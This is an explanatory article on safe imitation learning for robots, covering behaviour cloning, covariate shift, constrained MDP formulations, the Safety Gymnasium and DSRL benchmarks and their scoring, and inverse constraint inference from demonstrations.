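# Safe imitation learning: learning policies from demonstrations under safety constraints, and how the amount of data matters

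## What safe imitation learning is and what data it starts from

Safe imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns a task from recordings of someone else doing it and must also respect safety limits when it acts on its own. It combines two older fields, imitation learning and safe reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, engineers do not have to write a reward function, a numerical score for good behaviour, because the recordings show what good behaviour looks like. Safe reinforcement learning limits what agents may do as they learn by trial and error to increase their score. Safe imitation learning often has neither the score nor a written statement of the limits, which can be hard to specify. For example, few drivers could give a formula for how much room a careful driver leaves around a cyclist.

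A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes (the *state*) to an action. A *demonstration*, or *trajectory*, is one recorded episode of states and actions, produced by a person or another policy.

Most of what follows uses one example, in which a wheeled robot has to cross a room to a goal without entering hazard zones on the floor. The state is the robot's position, speed and distance readings, and the action is a forward speed and a turning rate. A person drives the robot across the room many times with a joystick, and the log of those drives is the data. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup on a real mobile robot, with two obstacles on the way to the goal and 114 episodes from a single operator.

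### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

The simplest way to use such a log is *behaviour cloning*, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: the recorded state is the input and the demonstrator's action is the right answer. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out the steps. Someone collects the demonstrations, chooses a network flexible enough to express the behaviour but not so flexible that it overfits, chooses a loss function, and fits the network. For a policy that outputs probabilities over actions, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood

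$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on what the demonstrator did. If the policy outputs a single action, the squared distance between its action and the demonstrator's does the same job; Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, use that version for a simulated racing car. Cloning needs no reward function and no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, which makes it cheap, and many of the more elaborate methods end in a weighted form of it.

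The behavioural cloning loss covers only the states the demonstrator visited, but the robot has to act in the states its own driving takes it to. If the cloned policy turns slightly late at a corner, for example, the robot might end up ten centimetres nearer a hazard zone than in any recorded drive. The network has no example from there, so it has to extrapolate. Its next error is likely to be larger, which takes the robot further from the recorded drives. *Covariate shift* is this movement, caused by the learner's own errors, into states the demonstrations don't contain. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting accumulation as compounding errors, and there is a body of theory on how fast they grow with episode length.

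Poorly recorded demonstrations make covariate shift worse. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, focus on biased collection and incomplete trajectories. For example, the operator may have always started from the same side of the room, or stopped recording before the last few metres.

When only the task matters, drift may delay the robot by a few seconds. Safety adds a difficulty, because a careful demonstrator avoids the states where the learner most needs instruction. The better the driver keeps clear of the hazard zones, the fewer examples the log contains of steering away from the edge of one.

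### Three meanings of "safe"

The standard way to write the problem down is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward $r$, a *cost* $c$ that penalises unsafe behaviour at each step, and a *cost limit* $b$. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le b,$$

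with

$$R = r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}, \qquad C = c_0+\gamma c_1+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}c_{T-1}.$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$. Their totals over an episode of $T$ steps are $R$, called the *return*, and $C$. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over episodes that policy $\pi$ produces, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. For the robot, $c_t$ is 1 at every step inside a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere. In imitation learning, the task has both a reward and a cost, but the learner often sees neither.

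This constraint concerns an average, and other readings of "safe" are possible. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven, of which three matter most here:

- A limit on expected total cost, as in the formula above.
- A limit at every step: $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi]=1$ for all $t$, so that no single step may cost more than $\xi$.
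- A limit on the probability of any violation: $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\,s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t\,]\le \delta$.

A small example shows how much these limits differ. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps without discounting, and set the expected-cost limit to $b=5$, the per-step limit to $\xi=0$ and the permitted probability of a violation to $\delta=0.01$. One policy crosses the room safely in nine episodes out of ten and drives through a hazard zone for 40 steps in the other. Its expected cost is $0.1\times 40=4$, so it meets the limit on expected cost. It fails the per-step limit because some steps cost 1, and it fails the probability limit because one episode in ten contains a violation, when only one in a hundred may. Another policy clips the corner of a zone for four steps in every episode, so its expected cost is also 4. The two policies may be about equally bad if the hazard is a wet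 patch of floor, but if it is a stairwell, the first robot falls in a tenth of its runs and the second falls in all of them.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that robot requirements are often naturally stated as probabilities, such as keeping the chance of hitting an obstacle during an episode below some figure, and that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number at 0.01 also caps the probability at 1%, but the reverse does not hold. Wachi and colleagues call such a substitute a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. For example, a robot that enters an unsafe zone once in 200 episodes and then spends 40 steps there has a violation probability of 0.5%, which meets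 the 1% limit, but its expected cost of 0.2 is twenty times the substitute limit.

The three readings of the limit are equivalent when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative in this setting, so an average of zero requires a cost of zero at practically every step of every episode. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) adopts a limit of zero because safety constraints are often hard prohibitions. In practice, its algorithm uses a very small positive limit, because the network that classifies steps as permitted or not never outputs complete certainty, so no policy could meet a limit of exactly zero.

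Wachi and colleagues note that requiring safety with probability one usually lowers reward, and they say the choice of constraint depends on the application. Papers on safe imitation mostly report average episode cost, a looser measure that can stay low even if a rare episode ends in disaster.

### Why a safe demonstrator does not make a safe policy

A policy cloned from a demonstrator who never enters a hazard zone may still enter one. Cao and Borrelli, who write that "safe labels alone do not give a safe policy," tested this in a racing simulation. Their demonstrator was a controller with a *safety filter*, a module that replaces each proposed action with the closest one it can certify as safe. With the filter on, the demonstrator committed no violations. A network trained on its actions and run without the filter broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes, compared with 55 of 360 when they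 cloned the unfiltered demonstrator.

Covariate shift is only part of the explanation, because this training procedure already collected the right action from the demonstrator in states that the learner had reached. The loss is another part. Cao and Borrelli observe that the error left after fitting takes no account of the constraint. A turn five degrees too far towards the hazard zone adds as much to a squared-error loss as one five degrees too far away from it.

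Averaging different demonstrations can do similar damage. If half the recorded drives pass a hazard zone on the left and half on the right, a network trained with squared error learns the mean steering angle, which points through the middle of the zone. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats the averaging of distinct strategies as a separate problem from covariate shift, and warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy's own actions determine its next observations.

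*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) reports the same gap with human demonstrators. People steered simulated robots by keyboard through four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a suite of control tasks with hazards, and their average safety cost was zero on all four. An imitator was then trained on 40 of these trajectories per task, using an adversarial method that rewards the policy for being hard to tell apart from the demonstrator. Its average cost ranged from about 34 to 98 per episode. The imitator had practised in the environment and experienced the results of its own mistakes, but it received no signal that they were unsafe. On the task of driving to a goal, it averaged 44.8, not far below the 49.2 of an agent that pursued reward with no safety signal at all. These averages come from three training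 runs with a wide spread, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the imitator's costs are clearly above zero.

All of this assumes that the demonstrations are safe. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) note in *SafeMIL* that ordinary offline imitation makes this assumption implicitly. If a fifth of the drives in the log cross a hazard zone, a policy that copies them faithfully will cross it too.

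A single performance figure can hide all of these failures. In the racing study, average lap times were nearly equal, at 5.144 seconds for plain cloning and 5.139 seconds for the study's own method, but violations occurred in 15.3% of episodes with plain cloning and 1.0% with the study's method. Lap times were averaged only over laps completed before the first violation, so leaving the track did not increase the average.

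Success rates have the same defect. In the mobile-robot trials of Seo and colleagues, three methods each reached the goal without a collision in eight runs out of ten, but they spent 0.69%, 3.81% and 4.89% of time steps too close to an obstacle. The policy at 3.81% was cloned from the cautious drives alone, and it took 36 seconds to reach the goal, while the other two took 16 or 17. With only ten trials per method, a difference of one or two successes could easily be luck, and the reported spreads separate the 0.69% from the other two rates but not those two from each other. Even so, the three policies behaved quite differently, which the 80% success rate alone would not show.

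### What the learner has to work with

Which method is possible depends mostly on what somebody has managed to record.

In the case with the least safety information, the learner has only a set of *safe demonstrations*. These show where the demonstrator went, but not whether it avoided other areas because they were dangerous or because they were out of the way. Knowing the reward helps the learner distinguish between these reasons. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the demonstrator takes the longer of two bridges because the shorter one has a lion on it. A learner that knows shorter routes earn more reward can see that the demonstrator gave up reward, and can infer that the short bridge is off limits without being told about the lion. This is called *inverse constraint learning*, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explicitly assumes that the reward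 function is available. The learner also needs an environment, usually a simulator, to find out what a reward-seeking agent would do under each candidate constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros start from the same information, but their method lowers the estimated value of states that look unlike the demonstrations instead of trying to identify the constraint.

A learner can use records of failure in place of the missing reward signal. Burnwal and colleagues argue in *SafeMIL* that labelling a whole trajectory as unsafe is easier than assigning a cost to every step, and that unsafe trajectories often arise without anyone seeking them, as vehicle accidents do. The robot's data might consist of five drives that ended with a wheel in a hazard zone and several hundred unlabelled drives. The labels don't show which steps made those five drives unsafe. SafeMIL also assumes that nearly all the unlabelled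 drives do the task well and differ chiefly in safety. Without this assumption, the learner would need a reward signal. The earlier method SafeDICE assumes that each unlabelled trajectory is either low-cost or high-cost, but Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) object in *OSIL* that real logs also contain the full range of costs in between.

Seo and colleagues start from a different practical problem. Drives that are both fast and safe are hard to collect, but it is easier to collect cautious drives and fast drives separately. From their 114 episodes, they used ten cautious and ten aggressive drives as the two labelled sets and the other 94 as unlabelled data. The approach works only if there is some way of driving whose states and actions are covered by both demonstrators. If the fast driver always cuts through the hazard zone and the cautious one always goes round by the far wall, the learner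 can only copy the cautious one.

Step-by-step *cost labels* are the most informative kind of record. They are easy to produce with a map of the floor, because a program can check each logged position against the hazard zones. *SafeMIL*, by Burnwal and colleagues, gives surgical robotics as an example where even defining the cost is hard. Offline safe reinforcement learning, the main family of methods for data with cost labels, also requires a reward label at each step.

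A *model of the dynamics* predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the robot can check a manoeuvre before making it. The safety filter in the racing study uses such a model to simulate the proposed action followed by a fallback of braking and steering to the centre line. It accepts the action only if the car stays on the track for 15 predicted steps. A related tool, the barrier function, is a mathematical expression that defines a safe region and is used to discourage or forbid actions that would leave it. Engineers usually specify it by hand, though *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) proposes learning one from unlabelled observations.

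Finally, there may be an *expert who can step in*. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the best-known scheme of this kind, the learner acts while the expert supplies the correct action for the states it reaches, and those corrections are added to the training data. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as gradually widening the training data to include states off the demonstrator's path. This directly addresses covariate shift, but it requires letting an unfinished policy act.

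This last point is why it matters so much whether *online* training, in which the learner acts in the environment, is allowed. *Offline* training uses only stored data and endangers nobody while it runs, but the consequences of the learner's errors become clear only after deployment. A good simulator, if one is available, removes much of this dilemma because the learner can make errors in it without endangering anyone.

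| What the learner has | Does it see reward? | Does it train by acting? | What it still has to work out | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | Yes, in the methods here | Yes, usually in a simulator | Which of the avoided states are dangerous | Inferring the constraint (Anwar and colleagues); penalising states the demonstrations do not cover (Papadopoulos and Vouros) |
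| Unlabelled data plus some unsafe-labelled trajectories | No | No | Which steps made the bad trajectories bad | Learning a cost (*SafeMIL*, *OSIL*); reweighting the mixed data (SafeDICE) |
| Separate cautious and fast demonstrators, plus unlabelled data | No | No | Which fast behaviour stays within what the cautious demonstrator did | Reweighting towards fast behaviour inside the safe region (Seo and colleagues) |
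| A cost label at every step | Usually | Either | How to trade return against cost, and what unrecorded actions would cost | Constrained optimisation with the known cost |
| A model of the dynamics | Not needed for imitation | Optional | Whether the model is accurate near the limits | Safety filters, barrier functions, training on corrected actions (Cao and Borrelli) |
| An expert who can step in | No | Yes | When to ask, and how to stay safe meanwhile | DAgger and its relatives |

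A project can fit more than one row. Cao and Borrelli, for example, have both a dynamics model and a demonstrator they can query at will. Estimating missing information to move to a row with more data is less promising. To build comparison methods, Seo and colleagues estimated reward and cost labels from their cautious, fast and unlabelled sets, then passed these to algorithms designed for measured labels. Two of the algorithms were safer than plain cloning but had much lower return. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the unlabelled set, which mixes safe and unsafe steps, so a classifier has to guess which is which.

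## The test environments and the scores they report

The scores in the following sections come mostly from Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. Offline methods usually take their data from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a collection of recorded episodes that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) presented in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Both come from safe reinforcement learning, where the learner receives a reward and a cost at every step. Imitation researchers have adapted them by hiding those numbers from the learner.

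### Safety Gymnasium

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, had three robots and three tasks and ran on the physics simulator MuJoCo. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) counts it among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, but by then the software that connected it to MuJoCo was no longer supported. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium*, which uses MuJoCo directly and adds robots, tasks, better camera images and scenes with several agents.

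Imitation studies mostly use two of the robots: Point, which has one control for moving and one for turning, and Car, which has two driven wheels. The suite also has two four-legged robots and a racing car. Five kinds of task matter here:

- **Goal.** The robot drives to a target. When it arrives, the target jumps to a new random position and the robot carries on until time runs out.
- **Button.** The robot has to touch whichever of several buttons is highlighted.
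- **Push.** The robot pushes a box to a target, which then moves.
- **Circle.** The robot earns reward by driving along a circle, but boundaries that it must not cross cut off part of the circle.
- **Velocity.** A simulated body with names like Ant, Hopper or Walker2d moves forward as fast as it can under a speed limit.

The dangers in the first three tasks are hazard zones on the floor, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins, all scattered around the scene. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) explains that task names combine the robot, the task and a difficulty level of 1 or 2, so PointGoal1 is the easier Goal task with the Point robot.

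A higher level can raise the cost incurred by an agent that ignores safety, but it doesn't always. Ji and colleagues trained such an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to pursue reward alone. Its average episode cost was 48 on PointGoal1 and 159 on PointGoal2, while its return stayed at about 26. On the Push task with the same robot, the cost fell from 58 to 43 at the higher level.

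The Point robot's state in PointGoal1 has 60 numbers. Twelve describe the robot's own motion, including acceleration, speed and rate of turn, and the other 48 are simulated distance readings that show where the goal and the obstacles are. Button tasks need more of these readings because there are more kinds of object to detect. Researchers can also use camera images, and some change the inputs further. For *SafeDreamer* (2023), the researchers rearranged the cameras and modified the state representation. Two papers can therefore report scores on PointGoal1 for robots that receive different inputs.

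Navigation tasks are also much more random than velocity tasks, because the scene changes from one episode to the next and some layouts happen to be easier. Ji and colleagues found that constrained algorithms got similar rewards on the velocity tasks but differed visibly on the navigation tasks, where their results also fluctuated more.

### Scoring one episode

At each step the simulator returns a reward and a cost. The usual rule in the Goal task pays the robot for the distance it has gained towards the target since the last step, plus 1 on arrival. If $d_t$ is the distance to the target after step $t$, the progress payments for one target add up to

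$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_{t-1}-d_t)=d_0-d_T,$$

where $d_0$ is the distance at the start and $d_T$ the distance at the end. Driving back and forth therefore earns nothing, and a robot that reaches no target and ends up further away than it started has a negative return.

As in the wheeled-robot example, the cost is usually 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. In the velocity tasks, the cost depends on the robot's speed, and the published totals are consistent with a cost of 1 for each step over the limit. For example, the reward-only agent controlling Ant had a total cost of 944 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

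Suppose the wheeled robot plays one 1,000-step episode of PointGoal1. It reaches five targets and gains nine metres towards them in total, so its return is $9+5=14$. On the way to the second target it cuts across a hazard zone and spends 22 steps inside. It later clips another for 15 steps. Its cost is $22+15=37$, and the other 963 steps cost nothing. (These numbers are invented, but they are of a realistic size.)

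The robot keeps going after each violation, and the shortcut may have raised its return by leaving time for another target. Whether 37 counts as safe depends on the limit. Ji and colleagues set it at 25 for every task, so a policy that averaged 37 would exceed it.

### How the DSRL data were made

DSRL covers 38 tasks. Safety Gymnasium supplies 21 of them, of which 16 use the Point and Car robots and five are velocity tasks. Another eight come from Bullet Safety Gym, which has similar tasks in a different physics simulator, with shorter episodes and additional robots such as drones. The remaining nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive, where collisions, leaving the road and speeding add to the cost. DSRL contains just over 75,000 trajectories, including 2,022 for PointGoal1.

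Liu and colleagues generated the robot demonstrations without human operators. They trained several constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and recorded episodes during training. They left the policies somewhat random to keep the behaviour varied. They then merged the recordings and plotted each trajectory as a point, with total cost on one axis and total reward on the other. A filter removed some of the points where they were crowded together. For MetaDrive, they instead varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model.

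The filtered DSRL data cover a wide range of costs and rewards, which suits a benchmark, but the proportion of safe and unsafe driving reflects the designers' choices. A log from a real fleet of robots would probably contain a lot of ordinary driving and few accidents, and the filter reduces that repetition.

Liu and colleagues test each algorithm at three cost limits, because a strict limit leaves few safe trajectories to learn from and many high-reward unsafe ones. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the same protocol. Each published score is an average over 180 episodes, with 20 for each combination of the three limits and three seeds. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results on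 the same 38 tasks.

### Normalised return and cost

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, since a good return is about 25 on PointGoal1 and several thousand on Ant. Liu and colleagues therefore rescale them:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average return and cost, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns on record for the task, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. If the limit is zero, a small positive number is added to the numerator and denominator of the cost fraction to avoid dividing by zero.

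If the recorded returns run from 0 to 28, a policy like the one above, whose episodes average a return of 14 and a cost of 37, has a normalised return of $14/28=0.5$. Its normalised cost is $37/20=1.85$ at the strictest limit, $37/40=0.93$ at the middle one and $37/80=0.46$ at the loosest. These three costs average 1.08, just above 1, the threshold between safe and unsafe in the results tables.

This averaging can hide a violation. If a policy behaves the same way whatever the limit, its average normalised cost on Safety Gymnasium is

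$$\frac{C_\pi}{3}\left(\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{80}\right)\approx 0.029\,C_\pi,$$

which stays below 1 until the cost reaches about 34. A policy with a cost of 34 therefore counts as safe, although it is 70% over the strictest limit. This happens in practice. Behaviour cloning on all the PointGoal1 data scored 0.95 in the tests by Liu and colleagues and so passed as safe, but that score corresponds to a raw cost of about 33.

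A policy that respects the safety limit may be unable to reach a normalised return of 1, because the highest recorded return may come from a trajectory that violated the limit. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, because a new policy can do worse or better than any recorded trajectory.

Other studies use the same terms for different calculations. Ji and colleagues divide return by their reward-only agent's return, and cost by 25. In their SafeMIL experiments, Burnwal and colleagues scale return so that a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs scores 1. For cost, they subtract the reference policy's cost instead of dividing by a limit. The table shows the same policy's scores on each scale. It uses the reward-only agent's measured return of 26.3 on PointGoal1, and assumes that the random policy has a return of 0 and the reference policy has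 a return of 20 and a cost of 25.

| Scale | A return of 14 becomes | A cost of 37 becomes | Value that counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 0.53 | 1.48 | At most 1 |
| Liu and colleagues (DSRL) | 0.50 | 1.85, 0.93 or 0.46, depending on the limit | Below 1 |
| Burnwal and colleagues (SafeMIL) | 0.70 | 12 | Close to 0 or below |

In the SafeMIL experiments, a normalised cost of 0 means that the policy is as safe as the reference policy, but the reference policy does not necessarily keep within any cost limit. The reference comes from COptiDICE, an offline constrained learning algorithm. When Liu and colleagues tested COptiDICE on the full DSRL data, its average normalised cost was above 1 on five of the six tasks that the SafeMIL study uses. Burnwal and colleagues trained it on a different selection of trajectories, so their reference policies may be safer, but a reader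 would need the raw costs to check.

### Turning recorded data into demonstrations

Researchers build an imitation problem from DSRL by sorting its trajectories according to their recorded rewards and costs, drawing a fixed number from the groups they want, and deleting the rewards and costs. The learner receives only states and actions, sometimes with one label for a whole group.

Burnwal and colleagues apply two thresholds. A trajectory counts as unsafe if it is above 50% in total reward and in the top quarter for total cost. It counts as safe if it is above 50% in reward and in the bottom quarter for cost. Their wording leaves open whether 50% refers to the ranking of the trajectories or to half the maximum reward. For each task, the learner gets 50 unsafe-labelled trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones that mix both groups. The groups differ as follows:

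| Task | Mean cost, safe group | Mean cost, unsafe group | Mean return, safe group | Mean return, unsafe group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d velocity | 12.1 | 324.7 | 2,502 | 2,941 |
| Swimmer velocity | 9.9 | 166.6 | 129 | 210 |
| Ant velocity | 16.5 | 221.3 | 1,865 | 2,865 |
| PointCircle2 | 12.0 | 255.1 | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 | 88.0 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| PointButton1 | 12.5 | 174.2 | 27.7 | 30.1 |

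The gap in cost between the two groups is large because the rule discards the middle half of the range. The groups are therefore easier to tell apart than they would be in a real log, where many drives are slightly unsafe. The safe group still includes some unsafe behavior, with an average cost of 10 to 16 per episode.

SafeMIL assumes that the groups differ mainly in safety. This assumption fits PointGoal1, where the returns are almost identical. It fits Ant much less well because the safe trajectories earn 35% less. Some loss is unavoidable in velocity tasks, since the speed that earns the reward also breaks the limit.

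Selecting episodes by total cost also does not distinguish careful policies from lucky ones. Liu and colleagues point out that in the Goal task the robot sometimes starts with a clear path to the target, and can then collect a high reward at no cost. Even a careless policy would look safe in such an episode, and a learner that copies it may learn to drive straight at the target, which is harmless only when nothing is in the way. The velocity tasks have little of this problem because their starting conditions hardly vary.

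One DSRL baseline instead selects demonstrations by a fixed limit, cloning only trajectories whose total cost is within the limit under test. A trajectory can therefore be used at a limit of 80 but excluded at 20. DSRL also includes filters that make the data harder to learn from. One removes the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half, so that nearly all the remaining high-reward behaviour is risky. Another makes a small share of high-cost trajectories look safe and successful.

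### Demonstrations by people

Papadopoulos and Vouros knew of no other public set of human demonstrations for Safety Gymnasium when they recorded theirs by keyboard. They released the demonstrations in 2026, for the tasks PointGoal1, PointCircle2, CarButton1 and CarPush2. Each task has a set of 40 trajectories, and all but CarButton1 also have sets of 80, 160 and 320. The description of the release, *Human-Generated Demonstrations for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, lists the robot's sensor readings, camera images, actions, rewards and an end-of-episode marker for each step. It lists no cost field, although Papadopoulos and Vouros write that they recorded cost. The omission matters mainly for checking the reported cost of zero.

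These demonstrations are more cautious than the safe trajectories that Burnwal and colleagues selected from DSRL. On PointGoal1, the human demonstrator averaged a return of 11.4 with zero cost, compared with 22.7 and a cost of 12 for the DSRL selection. On PointCircle2, the returns were 24.3 for the human and 39.2 for the DSRL selection. However, caution did not always mean a low return. On CarPush2, the demonstrator's return was 7.5, while a reward-only agent had a return of 1.5 and a cost of 245. People seem to find pushing a box with a car easier than the learning algorithm did.

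Human behaviour also changes over time. Papadopoulos and Vouros built the larger sets by adding new sessions over several days, and they suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted, so that similar situations were paired with different actions. The returns on CarPush2 are consistent with some drift. The first 40 trajectories averaged 7.5, and the averages for the larger sets imply about 9.3 for the last 160, so the demonstrator probably got better with practice. DSRL mixes many policies too, but each one chooses its action from the current state alone, whereas a person may also be following a plan made several seconds earlier, which the current state doesn't reveal.

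The human set is therefore better for testing how well methods learn from people, while DSRL is better for testing how well they learn from mixed and partly unsafe data. The human set has no unsafe trajectories, so methods that learn from failures cannot use it without adding some.

### What the scores leave out

Most papers report return and cost on these tasks, but no success rate. The Goal, Button and Push tasks have no natural end, since a new target appears whenever the robot reaches the old one. Researchers could count the targets reached, but published tables seldom include this count. An average return of 14 might come from a robot that works steadily through every episode, or from one that does very well in half the episodes and gets stuck in the rest.

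The cost is also crude because it counts steps. A robot that crosses a hazard zone at twice the speed incurs half the cost, though in a real building the faster crossing would often be more dangerous. The cost also treats a light touch on an obstacle the same as a hard collision if both last one step, and it adds together different kinds of violations.

Burnwal and colleagues are unusual in reporting the average cost of the worst 20% of runs as well as the overall average. The worst-run average is useful for deciding whether to let a robot near people. On PointGoal1, their method's policy had an average cost 5.6 higher than the reference policy's overall, but 40.7 higher in the worst 20% of runs.

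Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite does not cover every kind of constraint, particularly those that arise when people and machines work together, and that results may not transfer to complex real applications. Some evidence suggests that results don't transfer well even between simulators. The Circle tasks in Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym have almost identical definitions, but Liu and colleagues found that many algorithms that stayed within the limit in the Bullet version exceeded it in the Safety Gymnasium version. They attribute this to differences in the lengths of episodes and simulated time steps.

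## Inferring an unstated constraint from safe demonstrations

A log of careful driving lacks the per-step cost that a simulator provides. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the missing constraint from the reward that a demonstrator gives up, as in the example of the two bridges. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for deterministic and random environments, small sets of demonstrations, and multiple agents.

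### A detour on a small grid

In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom-right cell. It can move up, down or right, never enters the same cell twice, and loses one point per move. Of the nine possible routes, one runs along the bottom row and takes two moves, three take four moves, and five take six. In every demonstration, the robot goes up one row, right twice and down again, which takes four moves.

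Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that the probability of a permitted route with total reward $r$ is proportional to $e^{r}$, so the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks a high-reward route. If nothing is forbidden on the grid, the bottom row has a probability of 67% and the recorded route 9%. Forbidding a cell removes the routes through it and makes the remaining ones more likely.

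| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the recorded route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9.0% |
| Top middle | 4 | 9.6% |
| Bottom middle | 4 | 71% |
| Both | 1 | 100% |

Assuming that the bottom-middle cell is forbidden raises the likelihood of the five logged drives from about six in a million to 18%. Assuming instead that only the top-middle cell is forbidden barely raises it, because a reward-seeking robot would seldom have gone there anyway.

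In the last row of the table, forbidding both cells explains the log perfectly, although the demonstrator may have skipped the top row only because it was further. The likelihood never falls when the learner forbids another cell that the demonstrations don't visit, so a learner that uses only the likelihood tends to forbid everything missing from the log.

Other explanations fit the recorded drives too. The rule might forbid moving into the bottom-middle cell from certain directions, or it might cover the whole top row as well. There might be no rule at all, only a patch of rough floor with a ten-point penalty. These explanations can lead to different results on the next task. If the next target is in the top row, a learner that treats the whole row as forbidden can't reach it.

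According to Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers usually deal with this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. The preference for a small set is a convention, and the resulting set can leave out a real hazard that the demonstrator had no reason to approach.

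Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. It can add only constraints that every demonstration respects, so one careless drive through the bottom-middle cell would stop it from finding the rule. Scobee and Sastry also applied it to recordings of people walking. They first learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, then used later walks to detect a new obstacle.

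### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Checking cells one by one is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. The method of Anwar and colleagues, *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL), uses a neural network instead. The network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if action $a$ is permitted in state $s$. The score of a whole trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of its step scores, so one forbidden step brings it close to 0. The log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations, divided by $N$, is

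$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\beta r(\tau_i)+\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\bigr]-\log\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Here $\beta$ measures how consistently the demonstrator picks high-reward trajectories. The feasibility term, $\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)$, becomes very negative if the network marks something the demonstrator did as forbidden. The integral covers every trajectory, weighted by its reward and by how feasible the network rates it. Forbidding a high-reward trajectory that the demonstrator never took shrinks the integral and raises the likelihood, as forbidding the bottom-middle cell did on the grid.

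The integral is too large to compute, but training needs only its gradient, which samples can approximate:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx\bar g_{\text{demo}}-\bar g_{\text{policy}},\qquad g(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau).$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise the score of trajectory $\tau$ fastest. Its average over the demonstrations is $\bar g_{\text{demo}}$, and $\bar g_{\text{policy}}$ is its average over sampled trajectories from a policy that seeks reward under the current constraint. The algorithm alternates between the policy and the constraint:

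1. Train a policy to maximise reward, plus a bonus for varied behaviour, while keeping the average of $1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ below a small limit. A penalty weight called a Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't.
2. Run the policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
3. Update the network to raise $\zeta_\theta$ on the demonstrated steps and lower it on the policy's steps. Where the two behave alike, the changes cancel.
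4. Reuse the same trajectories for several updates, weighting each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. Stop when the constraint has changed so much that these trajectories no longer represent what a policy would do under it.
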